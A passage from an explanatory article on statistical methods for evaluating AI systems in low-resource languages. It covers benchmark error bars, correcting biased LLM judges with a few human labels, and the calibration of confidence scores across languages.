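If the prediction for the rare language is 70 and counts as two ratings, the range shrinks from 50–90 to 55–85. If the prediction is 40, which is badly wrong, the range becomes 25–80, wider than it would be without borrowing. Coverage stays at 75% however wrong the prediction is, because the new rating is still equally likely to take any place in the order.

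The reductions in width are similar to Burris and Hoff's. Bersson and Hoff found that 75% ranges were 17.6% narrower on average when there were three observations and the prediction was exactly right, and the gain was smaller for larger samples. On Minnesota radon data, where nearly half of the 85 counties had five measurements or fewer, borrowing information from other counties gave a narrower range in 68.3% of the counties they compared. They set coverage between about 67% and 80%, depending on the county's sample size.

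Conformal prediction is little use when answers are simply right or wrong, because the 95% set for the next answer will usually include both outcomes. It suits ratings, costs and completion times. It also can't help if the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the rated ones, for example because users bring harder texts than the testers chose.

### Error bars on AI benchmarks

Published AI evaluations often get even the interval for a single small test wrong. Bowyer and colleagues show that normal-approximation intervals extend past 100% or have zero width on real results from a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, but in their simulations its intervals also contained the true value too rarely. If a system gets all 20 questions right, every resample is perfect too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

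Intervals are even harder to get right when a test asks several questions about the same text. The standard fix is a clustered standard error, which adjusts the variance for the correlation between answers about the same text. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such tests and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors still missed their target coverage with small samples. A Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each text did better, but they generated the data from that same model, so its intervals were bound to do well on average, much as Fay–Herriot intervals do when the Fay–Herriot model is true.

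For a single test, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a uniform prior, which is equivalent to adding one right and one wrong answer. A tester with results from other languages can use a more informative prior. The beta-binomial model from earlier, which gives its prediction of 75% the weight of 46 answers, produces an interval of 59% to 81% for 12 correct answers out of 20. This interval is almost the same as the Fay–Herriot interval and has the same weakness for unusual languages, but it can never extend past 100%.

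Fogliato and colleagues tried the robust intervals of Armstrong and colleagues on language-model benchmarks. The intervals were about 20% narrower than direct ones on average, and for most datasets they covered the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, slightly below the intended 95%. These figures are averages over all the topics in a dataset, so we can't tell from them whether the intervals covered the topics on which a model did unusually badly. Other borrowed intervals have had lower coverage even on average. In Kim's survey comparison, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 82% to 86% of the time.

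An interval can also describe a different quantity from the one that matters. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran language models up to 80 times on each problem in small mathematics contests and calculated Bayesian intervals for their average success rates. They advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the estimates is at least about 2.8 times its standard error.

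Hariri and colleagues treat the problems as fixed. With 30 problems and 80 attempts per problem, their formula gives a standard error of at most about 1 percentage point. If the 30 problems are a sample from a larger set, the standard error can be about 9 points at 60% accuracy, and more attempts at the same problems barely reduce it. The narrower interval is right for ranking models on that contest, but the health service needs the wider one for 20 questions in a rare language, because its users will ask other questions.

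When a tester has very little data, a language model can supply a prediction, but its margin of error may be unreliable. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) cites a finding by Hobor and colleagues that 95% intervals from eleven language models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Zou and Liu asked two models from different companies to guess the coefficients of small regressions. Their errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, rewordings and models, so averaging 20 guesses was no more accurate than using one. The guesses helped on some datasets and did harm on others. Letting the data determine how much to trust them cut the harm from a wrong guess, measured against a standard weak prior, to about a quarter of what it was. In small-area estimation, a language model's guess can therefore be a feature in the regression, but A should come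 from marked answers.

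## Using automated judges when human labels are scarce

All the methods so far need answers that people have marked, and few people can mark answers in a rare language. Many testers therefore use an automated judge, a model that scores another system's answers in place of a person. Some judges are ordinary language models told to grade each answer, for example from 1 to 5. Others are reward models, which developers train specifically to give answers a numerical quality score. A judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply in any language it handles at all, so testers are most tempted to use one where human labels are scarcest.

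Judges are also weakest in rare languages because, like other systems, they were trained on little text in them. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) also point out that few models can handle a rare language, so the judge may well be the same model that wrote the answers, and language models tend to overrate their own text.

Doğruöz and colleagues searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention automated judges. Only 33 used a judge to evaluate outputs in several languages or in a low-resource one. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but often not in the languages where a check was most needed. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers did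 not check the judge, and three of those eight used it on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

### Scores that depend on the language

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated judges give the same answer the same score in every language. It used questions and answers in English and professional translations into 22 other languages. Four language models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them. The average grades in the highest- and lowest-scoring languages were about 0.4 to 0.5 points apart. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest grades, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. With the reward models, languages with less text on the web generally scored higher (a rank correlation of −0.81). AI systems usually perform worse in low-resource languages, so this bias hides the shortfall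 that a tester is looking for.

Developers usually check a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. This check cannot detect whether a judge gives equally good answers higher scores in one language than in another, because adding half a point to every Hindi answer's score leaves the ranking within Hindi unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tested reward models whose pairwise accuracy was often above 90%. When they set a single pass mark for all languages, at the median score, the models' pass rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, and by up to 34 points even where pairwise accuracy exceeded 95%. One model passed about a quarter of a set of answers in English and two thirds of the same answers in Ukrainian.

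Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also favoured lower-resource languages, with pass rates 14 to 33 points apart. Neither is among the best models now, and all 23 languages have far more text online than a language such as Wolof. We therefore don't know how large the bias is in the strongest current judges or for the rarest languages.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a judge applies a lower standard in languages where its predictions are less certain. Languages whose text the reward models predicted less well did get higher scores, but large differences between languages remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Within a single language, chat answers that were harder to predict mostly got lower scores.

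Correcting each language's scores for its average shift reduced the differences in pass rates by 61% on average. Zhou and colleagues could measure that shift because the content was the same in every language. But when a real system's answers score higher in Hindi than in Italian, a tester cannot tell from the judge's scores alone whether the Hindi answers are better or the judge scores Hindi more leniently.

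### Verdicts that change between languages

A judge can also be inconsistent about individual answers. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five language models matching material in up to 18 languages at a time, and 25 languages in all. The material covered question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so the correct verdict was always "correct". They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

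κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the judge gives the same verdict on the same item in two different languages, and Pₑ is how often it would do so if its verdicts in different languages were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu put the average at about 0.3, although the values in their main results average 0.24 for right-or-wrong verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

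Despite the low kappa of 0.24, GPT-4o's verdicts on the mathematics answers agreed across languages 80% of the time. It accepted 85% of the answers, so even unrelated verdicts would agree 74% of the time. But its mistakes mostly differed between languages. When it rejected a correct answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language only about 35% of the time.

Verdicts in low-resource languages agreed least with the English verdicts. For mathematics in Telugu, one judge's verdicts were almost unrelated to its verdicts on the same answers in English. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably helped. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote of three judges, which was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but for right-or-wrong verdicts it beat the best of the three on only two of the five tasks.

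If an automated judge's scores are all off by the same amount, a tester with a few human labels can estimate that amount and subtract it. But erratic verdicts carry less information about which answers are right, and adjusting the average can't recover the lost information.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a way to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. Suppose a system has answered 500 questions in a rare language, and the judge passes 80% of the answers. People who speak the language then mark 25 of the answers, chosen at random. They pass 16 of them, or 64%, while the judge passes 21 of the same 25, or 84%. The judge's pass rate on these answers is 20 points too high, so the tester subtracts 20 points from 80% and gets a corrected estimate of 60%:

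corrected estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

The calculation can also start from the 64% of labelled answers that people passed. The judge passed 84% of the labelled answers but 80% of all answers, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly too favourable. The estimate therefore comes down by 4 points, to 60%. This is the correction used earlier for question difficulty, with the judge's verdict as the feature. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, note that survey statisticians have used the same estimator since at least 1976.

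If the labelled answers are a random sample, the corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give its variance, and the standard error is the square root of that:

√(variance of (human label − judge's verdict)/n + variance of judge's verdicts/N)

Here n is 25 and N is 500. Suppose the judge passes all 16 answers that people pass, and disagrees with people on only five of the 25. The standard error is then √(0.16/25 + 0.16/500), or 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the 25 labels alone. The 500 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as nine more human labels would. Having the judge mark 5,000 answers would reduce the standard error only to 8.0 points, because nearly all of the error comes from having only 25 labels.

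The tester cannot tell from the totals of 21 and 16 how useful the judge is. If the judge had passed only 13 of the 16 answers that people passed, and 8 of the 9 that people failed, the totals and the corrected estimate would be the same. But the standard error would be 12.8 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the judge.

Even in the better case, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 76%, so it is unclear whether the system meets the health service's 70% requirement. A tester who treated the judge's 500 verdicts as human labels would report 80%, plus or minus 3.5 points, and approve the system.

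Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against ever running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding in Arawjo's simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because a consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

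### Deciding how much to rely on the judge

A refinement called power tuning adds a weight, λ, to the judge's contribution:

people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is close to the slope from regressing the human labels on the judge's verdicts. In the example with five disagreements, λ is about 0.76, which gives an estimate of 61% with a standard error of 7.9 points. In the example with 11 disagreements, the slope is slightly below 0, so the tester would set λ to 0 and use only the human labels.

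With the best λ and many judge verdicts, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. At a ρ² of 0.4, 25 labels with the judge give the same precision as about 42 without it, and at 0.2 they match about 31. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from a ρ² of about 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge with five disagreements is in between, at 0.34. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

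Small samples make λ hard to choose. When Emmenegger and colleagues estimated it from the same few labels they used for the correction, the intervals were too narrow and contained the true value too rarely. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage, but it can lose precision if the judge is poor. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) corrected simulated survey answers with 100 human ones. Their estimates with λ at 1 were on average less precise than estimates from the human answers alone, while those with a tuned λ were slightly more precise.

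A tester with labels in other languages can estimate λ from those instead. Any value chosen without looking at this language's labels leaves the estimate unbiased, so a poor choice only makes the estimate less precise.

The interval can also be too narrow if the judge and the people agree on all 25 answers. The differences then have no variance, and the formula gives a standard error of only 1.8 points. If the judge's true error rate is 10%, this happens about one time in 14. A perfect score on a short test creates the same problem, and the tester should not trust the narrow interval.

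### Corrections borrowed from elsewhere

Measuring the judge's errors only in English and using the same correction for every language would take fewer human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from disease testing, makes this possible in principle. It takes the judge's overall pass rate, subtracts the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and divides the result by J, the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes.

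Suppose the judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in English, so J is 0.75. For the rare language, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.20)/0.75 = 80%, the same as the judge's uncorrected figure, although the labels in that language point to about 60%. In those 25 answers, the judge passed five of the nine wrong ones, or 56%. The formula is right only if the judge makes each kind of mistake as often in the rare language as in English, and the results of Zhou and colleagues make that doubtful.

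Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same shortcut across AI systems instead of languages. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. In Fiedler's case study, a shared correction ranked the weaker system higher with high confidence. In simulations, power-tuned correction with separate labels for each system kept coverage close to the intended level. Labels for an older system's answers in a language therefore cannot replace labels for the current system's answers.

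### Shrinking the corrected estimates

Groups can still share information after the tester has corrected each one with its own labels. The method of Li and Ignatiadis starts with a power-tuned corrected estimate for each group, then shrinks it toward the judge's average for all the group's unlabelled answers. The weight on the corrected estimate has the same form as in the Fay–Herriot model:

ω / (ω + variance of the corrected estimate)

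The number ω is the same for all groups and plays the role of A. It is large when the judge's averages are often far from the truth. Li and Ignatiadis choose the ω that gives the lowest estimated total squared error over all groups. Their error estimate accounts for the judge's scores contributing to both figures.

In the example, the untuned correction gives 60% with a variance of 0.0067. If the judge's averages are typically off by 10 points across languages, ω is about 0.01 and the weight is 0.60. The estimate is then 0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 80% = 68%. If the averages are typically off by 20 points, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 63%.

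Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on two collections with enough labels to serve as the truth. The first had about 200 to 900 reviews for each of 200 food products, and the aim was to estimate each product's average star rating. The judge was a small language model, used either as released or after further training on reviews of other products, that predicted the stars from the text. The second collection had galaxy images in 122 groups, and the aim was to estimate the share of spiral galaxies in each group, with an image classifier as the judge. In each of 200 random splits, the methods could use a fifth of the labels. The table gives the mean squared error as a percentage of the error from using the labels alone.

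| Method | Reviews, basic judge | Reviews, trained judge | Galaxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge alone | 170 | 16 | 347 |
| Corrected and tuned | 44 | 26 | 49 |
| Corrected, tuned and shrunk | 35 | 14 | 43 |

With the basic judge and the galaxy classifier, the correction produced most of the improvement and shrinkage added a little. The trained judge's average was already more accurate than the corrected estimate, and shrinking the corrected estimate toward it nearly halved the remaining error. These groups were not very small, though. A fifth of the reviews were labeled, so a product with 200 reviews had 40 labels, and many products had more.

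The final method improved accuracy on average, but it was less accurate than the labels alone for between 19% and 33% of groups, depending on the dataset. Li and Ignatiadis leave confidence intervals to future work. They suggest building on the robust intervals of Armstrong and colleagues, which maintain coverage on average across groups but not necessarily for each group.

Neither dataset shows what would happen if the judge were too generous in low-resource languages. Those languages usually have the fewest labels, so the method would shrink their estimates most, toward averages that are too high. Medicare's model had the same problem with small hospitals, and a similar fix should help here. The tester can shrink toward a regression prediction based on both the judge's raw average and the amount of text online in that language, rather than toward the raw average alone.

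### Learning the judge's errors from other groups

Emmenegger and colleagues borrow from other languages at an earlier step. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. To estimate the average human rating in one language, the tester first uses the labelled answers from all the other languages to fit a curve that predicts the human rating from the judge's score. Emmenegger and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. The tester then replaces every judge score in the target language with the curve's prediction. Finally, the tester corrects the average of these predictions with the target language's own labels, as before.

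The last step keeps the interval valid for each group. If the judge gives unusually high scores in this language, the curve's predictions will be too high, but the language's own labels will correct the error in the estimate. A bad curve makes the interval wider without introducing bias. The interval's validity still depends on a large-sample approximation, which can be poor with 20 labels.

However, Emmenegger and colleagues prove that if the curve fitted on the other groups is a straight line, which only multiplies the judge's scores by a constant and adds another, the result is asymptotically no better than power-tuned correction within the group. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate depends on the judge's scores only through their correlation with the human labels, and a straight-line adjustment does not change the size of that correlation. But if the best straight line explains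 40% of the variance in human ratings and the best curve explains 50%, using the curve reduces the variance of the estimate by a sixth.

This method therefore does not help a tester whose judge only passes or fails answers, because with two possible verdicts every curve is a straight line through two points. Data from other languages could still help the tester choose λ, a small-sample problem that the proof does not cover. Any further gain requires a judge that gives graded scores.

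Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to language models' answers about the 2024 US presidential election. They tested whether answers to the same question changed substantively when users mentioned their race or party, for example by starting with "I am a Democrat." They compared 24 pairs of prompt versions for each of three models, giving 72 groups of 186 questions each. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how similar the two answers to each question were in meaning.

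People rated 40 pairs of answers in each group, with five ratings per pair, totaling 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. The corrected estimates for each group had narrower intervals when Emmenegger and colleagues first recalibrated the judge's scores using data from the other 71 groups. They fixed λ at 1 for this comparison because tuning it would have made the intervals misleadingly narrow. Nobody knows the true average human rating for all 186 questions in any group, so the study cannot show whether the intervals contained it.

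To check accuracy, they repeated the exercise, treating GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and using the older GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Recalibration with the other groups gave the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals of the methods they compared. This is encouraging, but two models from the same company may differ in a more regular way than a model and a group of people do.

The groups in this study were also alike in that all the answers were in English and the same kind of people rated them. In simulations where the relation between the judge's scores and the truth differed greatly between groups, a curve learned from other groups was much less useful. Emmenegger and colleagues offer a version that mixes this curve with one fitted to the group's own labels, but it needs more labels to work well. When the groups are languages, a reasonable compromise might be to learn the curve from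 languages with similar amounts of text online.

For a decision about one language, such as the health service's, recalibration is better than shrinkage because the language's own labels still determine the correction. Emmenegger and colleagues note that the two methods can be combined, but adding shrinkage would remove the guarantee for each group.

### What people have to label in each group

Data from other groups can be used to estimate λ and the shape of the curve, and can give some idea of whether the judge is worth using. They can't be used to measure the judge's average error in this group, so people have to label some of the group's own answers. The sample should be random and include both answers the judge passed and answers it failed. If people check only the failures, they will miss the wrong answers that the judge passed. A tester who samples failures at a higher rate than passes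 has to weight the labels to compensate.

The labels have to cover the system under test and the language its users will read the answers in, since a judge may rate an English translation differently from the original. Doğruöz and colleagues also recommend recording annotators' language skills and expertise, because people who don't know a text's dialect may also misjudge it. If the tester has used some labels to improve the judge's instructions, the correction needs labels that weren't used for this, or the judge will look more accurate than it is. Krsteski and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, it is better to use most human answers for correction than for training the model.

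Fifteen labels are a bare minimum, and most decisions about a single group need far more. At 60% accuracy, reaching a standard error of 5 points takes 96 labels without a judge, or about 67 with 500 verdicts from a judge whose ρ² is 0.34. If nobody has labelled any answers in a language, the judge's average for that language can't be corrected and can serve only as one feature in a regression.

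## Confidence scores on rare languages and users

A health service may know that a system answers about 70% of questions correctly in a language, but a nurse reading one answer still has to decide whether to trust it. The system's confidence score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual accuracy in that language. Most research on calibration has used English.

### Calibration in over 100 languages

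*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of calibration across languages. It tested eight families of language models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that people had translated. One benchmark covered 15 languages and another covered 122 language variants. The study measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose.

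The table shows results for five of the models on the 15-language benchmark. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 50% means the scores are no better than chance at telling the two apart.

| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | Ranking, English | Ranking, other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
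| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66% | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82% | 73% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 75% | 68% |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 65% | 56% |

Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. Llama 3 was mostly underconfident outside English, with an average confidence of about 35% and an accuracy of about 41%. That gap is much smaller than its calibration error of 23.1%, so within a single language its confidence scores must have been too high for some answers and too low for others. Raising all the scores by the same amount would not fix these errors. Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages, had almost the same calibration error in English as in other languages.

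Llama 3's calibration error in Yoruba was 8.2%, its lowest after English, but its confidence scores were little help in finding the answers it got right. It got 27% of the Yoruba questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its average confidence was 29%.

Llama 3 had the same problem when it wrote its own answers. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, its calibration error on factual questions was 18% in English and 35% in other languages. On mathematics, it was 15% in English and 30% in other languages. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in those least like English.

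### Newer models

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 much newer open-weight models in November 2026. The models had 26 to 57 billion parameters, and nearly all were built on Gemma 4 or recent versions of Qwen. Their developers had trained them to choose between fixed options, for example to judge whether a request is harmful. On matching questions in 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9. In Malay, the two fell by nearly the same amount.

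Suppose an application accepts only answers above a certain confidence, and its developer sets this threshold so that 95% of the accepted English answers are right. If 90% of the accepted Tamil answers are right at the same threshold, the error rate among accepted answers is twice as high for Tamil as for English.

Models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4. The Qwen3.8 models' confidence also tracked their accuracy less closely. A calibration check on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both do equally well in English.

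Du and colleagues also found that machine translation can make the problem look smaller. In a Tamil reading test, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English when people had translated the questions, but only 6.2 points lower when a language model had. Overconfidence also looked smaller, probably because a language model's translation stays closer to the English original. A tester who can use only 30 questions in a rare language should have people write or translate them.

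Neither study includes the strongest closed models, and both divide answers by language or subject rather than by the kind of person asking. A system could be well calibrated in Spanish overall and still be overconfident with older users who describe their symptoms in unusual ways.

### Better scores from earlier layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in the smaller version of Llama 3), and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues converted every layer's output in the same way and recorded the probability each layer gave to the answer the model eventually chose. In English, this probability became better calibrated all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best calibrated a few layers before the end.

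They suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way in every language, while training on mostly English text has shaped the last layers. The results fit this explanation, as does the large gap between English and other languages in the models trained most heavily on English. But they did not train a model differently to see whether the effect disappeared, so the cause is still uncertain.

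The table shows how much the earlier layers helped Llama 3 on separate test questions. The figures are averages over all 15 languages.

| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer | 22.4% | 64% |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3% | 71% |
| Average of several good layers, the same for all languages | 11.8% | 74% |
| Average of good layers chosen for each language | 6.0% | 73% |
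| The same, with a further correction for each language | 3.1% | 69% |

Choosing the layers separately for each language worked best, but it used 1,000 marked questions per language. When Zhou and colleagues used only 100, their choice of layers overlapped with the original by about half. A tester with 30 marked answers would do better to use the layers that work well across other languages, which removes nearly half the error. All of this requires access to the model's internal calculations, which developers of closed systems rarely give to outsiders.

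### A probe trained in French

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal state to predict whether the model's answer is right. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained one on French answers and applied it to five other languages without using any marked answers in those languages. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on two sets of questions, one from web searches and one from exams.

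| Language | Ranking, search questions | Calibration error, search questions | Ranking, exam questions | Calibration error, exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 82% | 12% | 78% | 16% |
| Spanish | 82% | 20% | 74% | 21% |
| English | 70% | 22% | 72% | 24% |
| Polish | 73% | 24% | 75% | 27% |
| Russian | 80% | 16% | 72% | 42% |
| Japanese | 64% | 16% | 72% | 31% |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the French probe's ranking gets worse as languages become less similar to French. The clearest case is Japanese search questions, which a probe trained on Japanese answers ranked 23 points better than the French probe did. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the French probe did as well on Russian search questions as one trained in Russian.

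Calibration was harder to predict. The same probe had an error of 16% on Russian search questions and 42% on Russian exam questions. When they trained a probe on each of the six languages in turn, calibration carried over best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. A probe trained on French learns both what a right answer looks like and how often the model is right in French. If the model is right less often in another language, the probe's scores there tend to be too high, even if they rank the answers well.

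That is encouraging for rare languages, because correcting the average level of the scores takes far fewer marked answers than training a new probe. The probe was also much better calibrated than the model's own stated confidence, which had an error of 59% on Spanish search questions. But all six languages have plenty of text online, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect worse results for languages with less.

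### Confidence that ignores the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence scores respond correctly to wording and meaning. They applied ten confidence measures to 11 language models, using only English. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, the scores correctly stayed almost the same.

Xia and colleagues then had each model answer the same question ten times. Answers with the same meaning got similar confidence scores, but so did answers with different meanings, which usually can't all be right. When the models stated their confidence in words, scores on science questions were on average 0.03 further apart for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of the ten methods reached only 0.21.

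Ordinary calibration tests can miss this fault. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer a score equal to the chance of getting that question right, regardless of what the answer said. These scores had a calibration error of about 1% and a ranking score of 83%. If a nurse asks a system the same question twice and it recommends two different doses, it could give both 85% confidence.

Scores also depend on how the tester obtains them. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports persistent disagreement between the confidence models express in words and the confidence in their internal probabilities. The tester should therefore check the kind of score the nurse will see.

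### Facts that appear once in training

A system can also have too little evidence about a subject in a language it handles well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so the date has to be in its training data.

Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a model's training data contain a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of the birthdays in new text of the same kind will be ones the model has never seen. It can only guess these, and a guess is right about one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues conclude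 that the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is guaranteed to be at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

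The theorem is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would no longer match the text it learned from, so δ would be large. A calibrated base model's probabilities can still be a useful warning, because they should be spread over many dates when the model hasn't learned the right one. Later training can make this warning less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

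They also blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", because guessing then never lowers the score. They propose telling the model a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

This theory does not cover every rare case. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, points out that this statistical reason for errors does not apply to facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, or to things a model can work out, such as arithmetic. Much of a rare language follows rules that a model can learn, but specialized medical terms are more like birthdays, which a model has to memorize. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models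 were more likely to invent information about a concept the rarer it was in their training data.

### How far training resembles shrinkage

A small-area estimate for a group with few answers relies mostly on what other groups have in common. A model trained on little data about a language or subject does something similar. The match is exact in a simple regression that has an overall average and a separate adjustment for each group, if training adds a penalty of λ times each squared adjustment. The best adjustment for a group with n cases is then n/(n + λ) times the gap between the group's own average and the overall one. This is the weight n/(n + M) from earlier, with λ in place of M.

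Developers often train neural networks with a similar penalty on large weights. But all groups share those weights, so there is no formula for how far the penalty pulls the results for one language.

Confidence scores behave as if pulled toward an average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models in English, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

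In one test, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They compared these answers with the true chances from US life tables. For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34% when the true chance was about 10%. Across all the ranges, they measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, using a slope that would be 0 if confidence fully reflected difficulty and 1 if it did not respond at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six, so the confidence of those six changed only about a quarter as much as it should have. They favour a statistical explanation, that any noisy measure of difficulty produces this pattern. Du and colleagues' results outside English look similar, with confidence dropping about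 half as much as accuracy.

The content of answers can also move toward the average. Wang and colleagues studied survey answers simulated by language models and found that differences between demographic groups were typically too small. But some differences were reversed. Pulling two groups toward a common average can't reverse the difference between them, so the models' answers also reflected mistaken ideas about particular groups.

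The comparison with shrinkage also fails in more basic ways. In the Fay–Herriot model, the between-group variance A determines how much each group's estimate borrows from the others, but a neural network has no explicit value of A for languages. Its training mainly rewards predicting text, most of it in common languages, so nothing makes it borrow the right amount to answer accurately in Wolof.

A trained network's output also doesn't show how much it borrowed from similar cases. The health service knows that three quarters of the weight in its 71% estimate is on the prediction, but a nurse can't tell whether a recommended dose comes from many texts about that drug or from the usual doses of similar drugs.

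Borrowing also works differently for single facts. The average income in a county is a reasonable first guess for a small town, because most towns are fairly close to it, but no average birthday is nearly right for everyone. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The answers were believable because the model had learned what a birthday looks like.

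### Recalibrating with 30 marked answers

The simplest fix is to apply one correction to all languages. A common method is temperature scaling, which uses a single number to move every score toward or away from an even split between the options. It works if the scores are wrong in the same way across languages. For Aya, which was overconfident in every language, it reduced the average calibration error from 24.4% to 15.4%. For Llama 3, whose errors differed between languages, the average calibration error rose slightly, from 22.4% to 23.4%.

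A separate correction for each language avoids this problem but needs more data. Du and colleagues reduced the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9% using 500 marked questions per language. They also set a separate confidence threshold for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted answers. Accuracy was 93.7% with 50 marked questions per language and 94.7% with 200, compared with 92.5% with the English threshold.

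With only 30 marked answers, the tester can shrink the language's own correction toward the general one. Suppose the system gave ten answers 90% confidence, ten 80% and ten 70%, and got 18 of the 30 right. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 60%. The tester converts each score p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and adds the same number, called an offset, to all of them.

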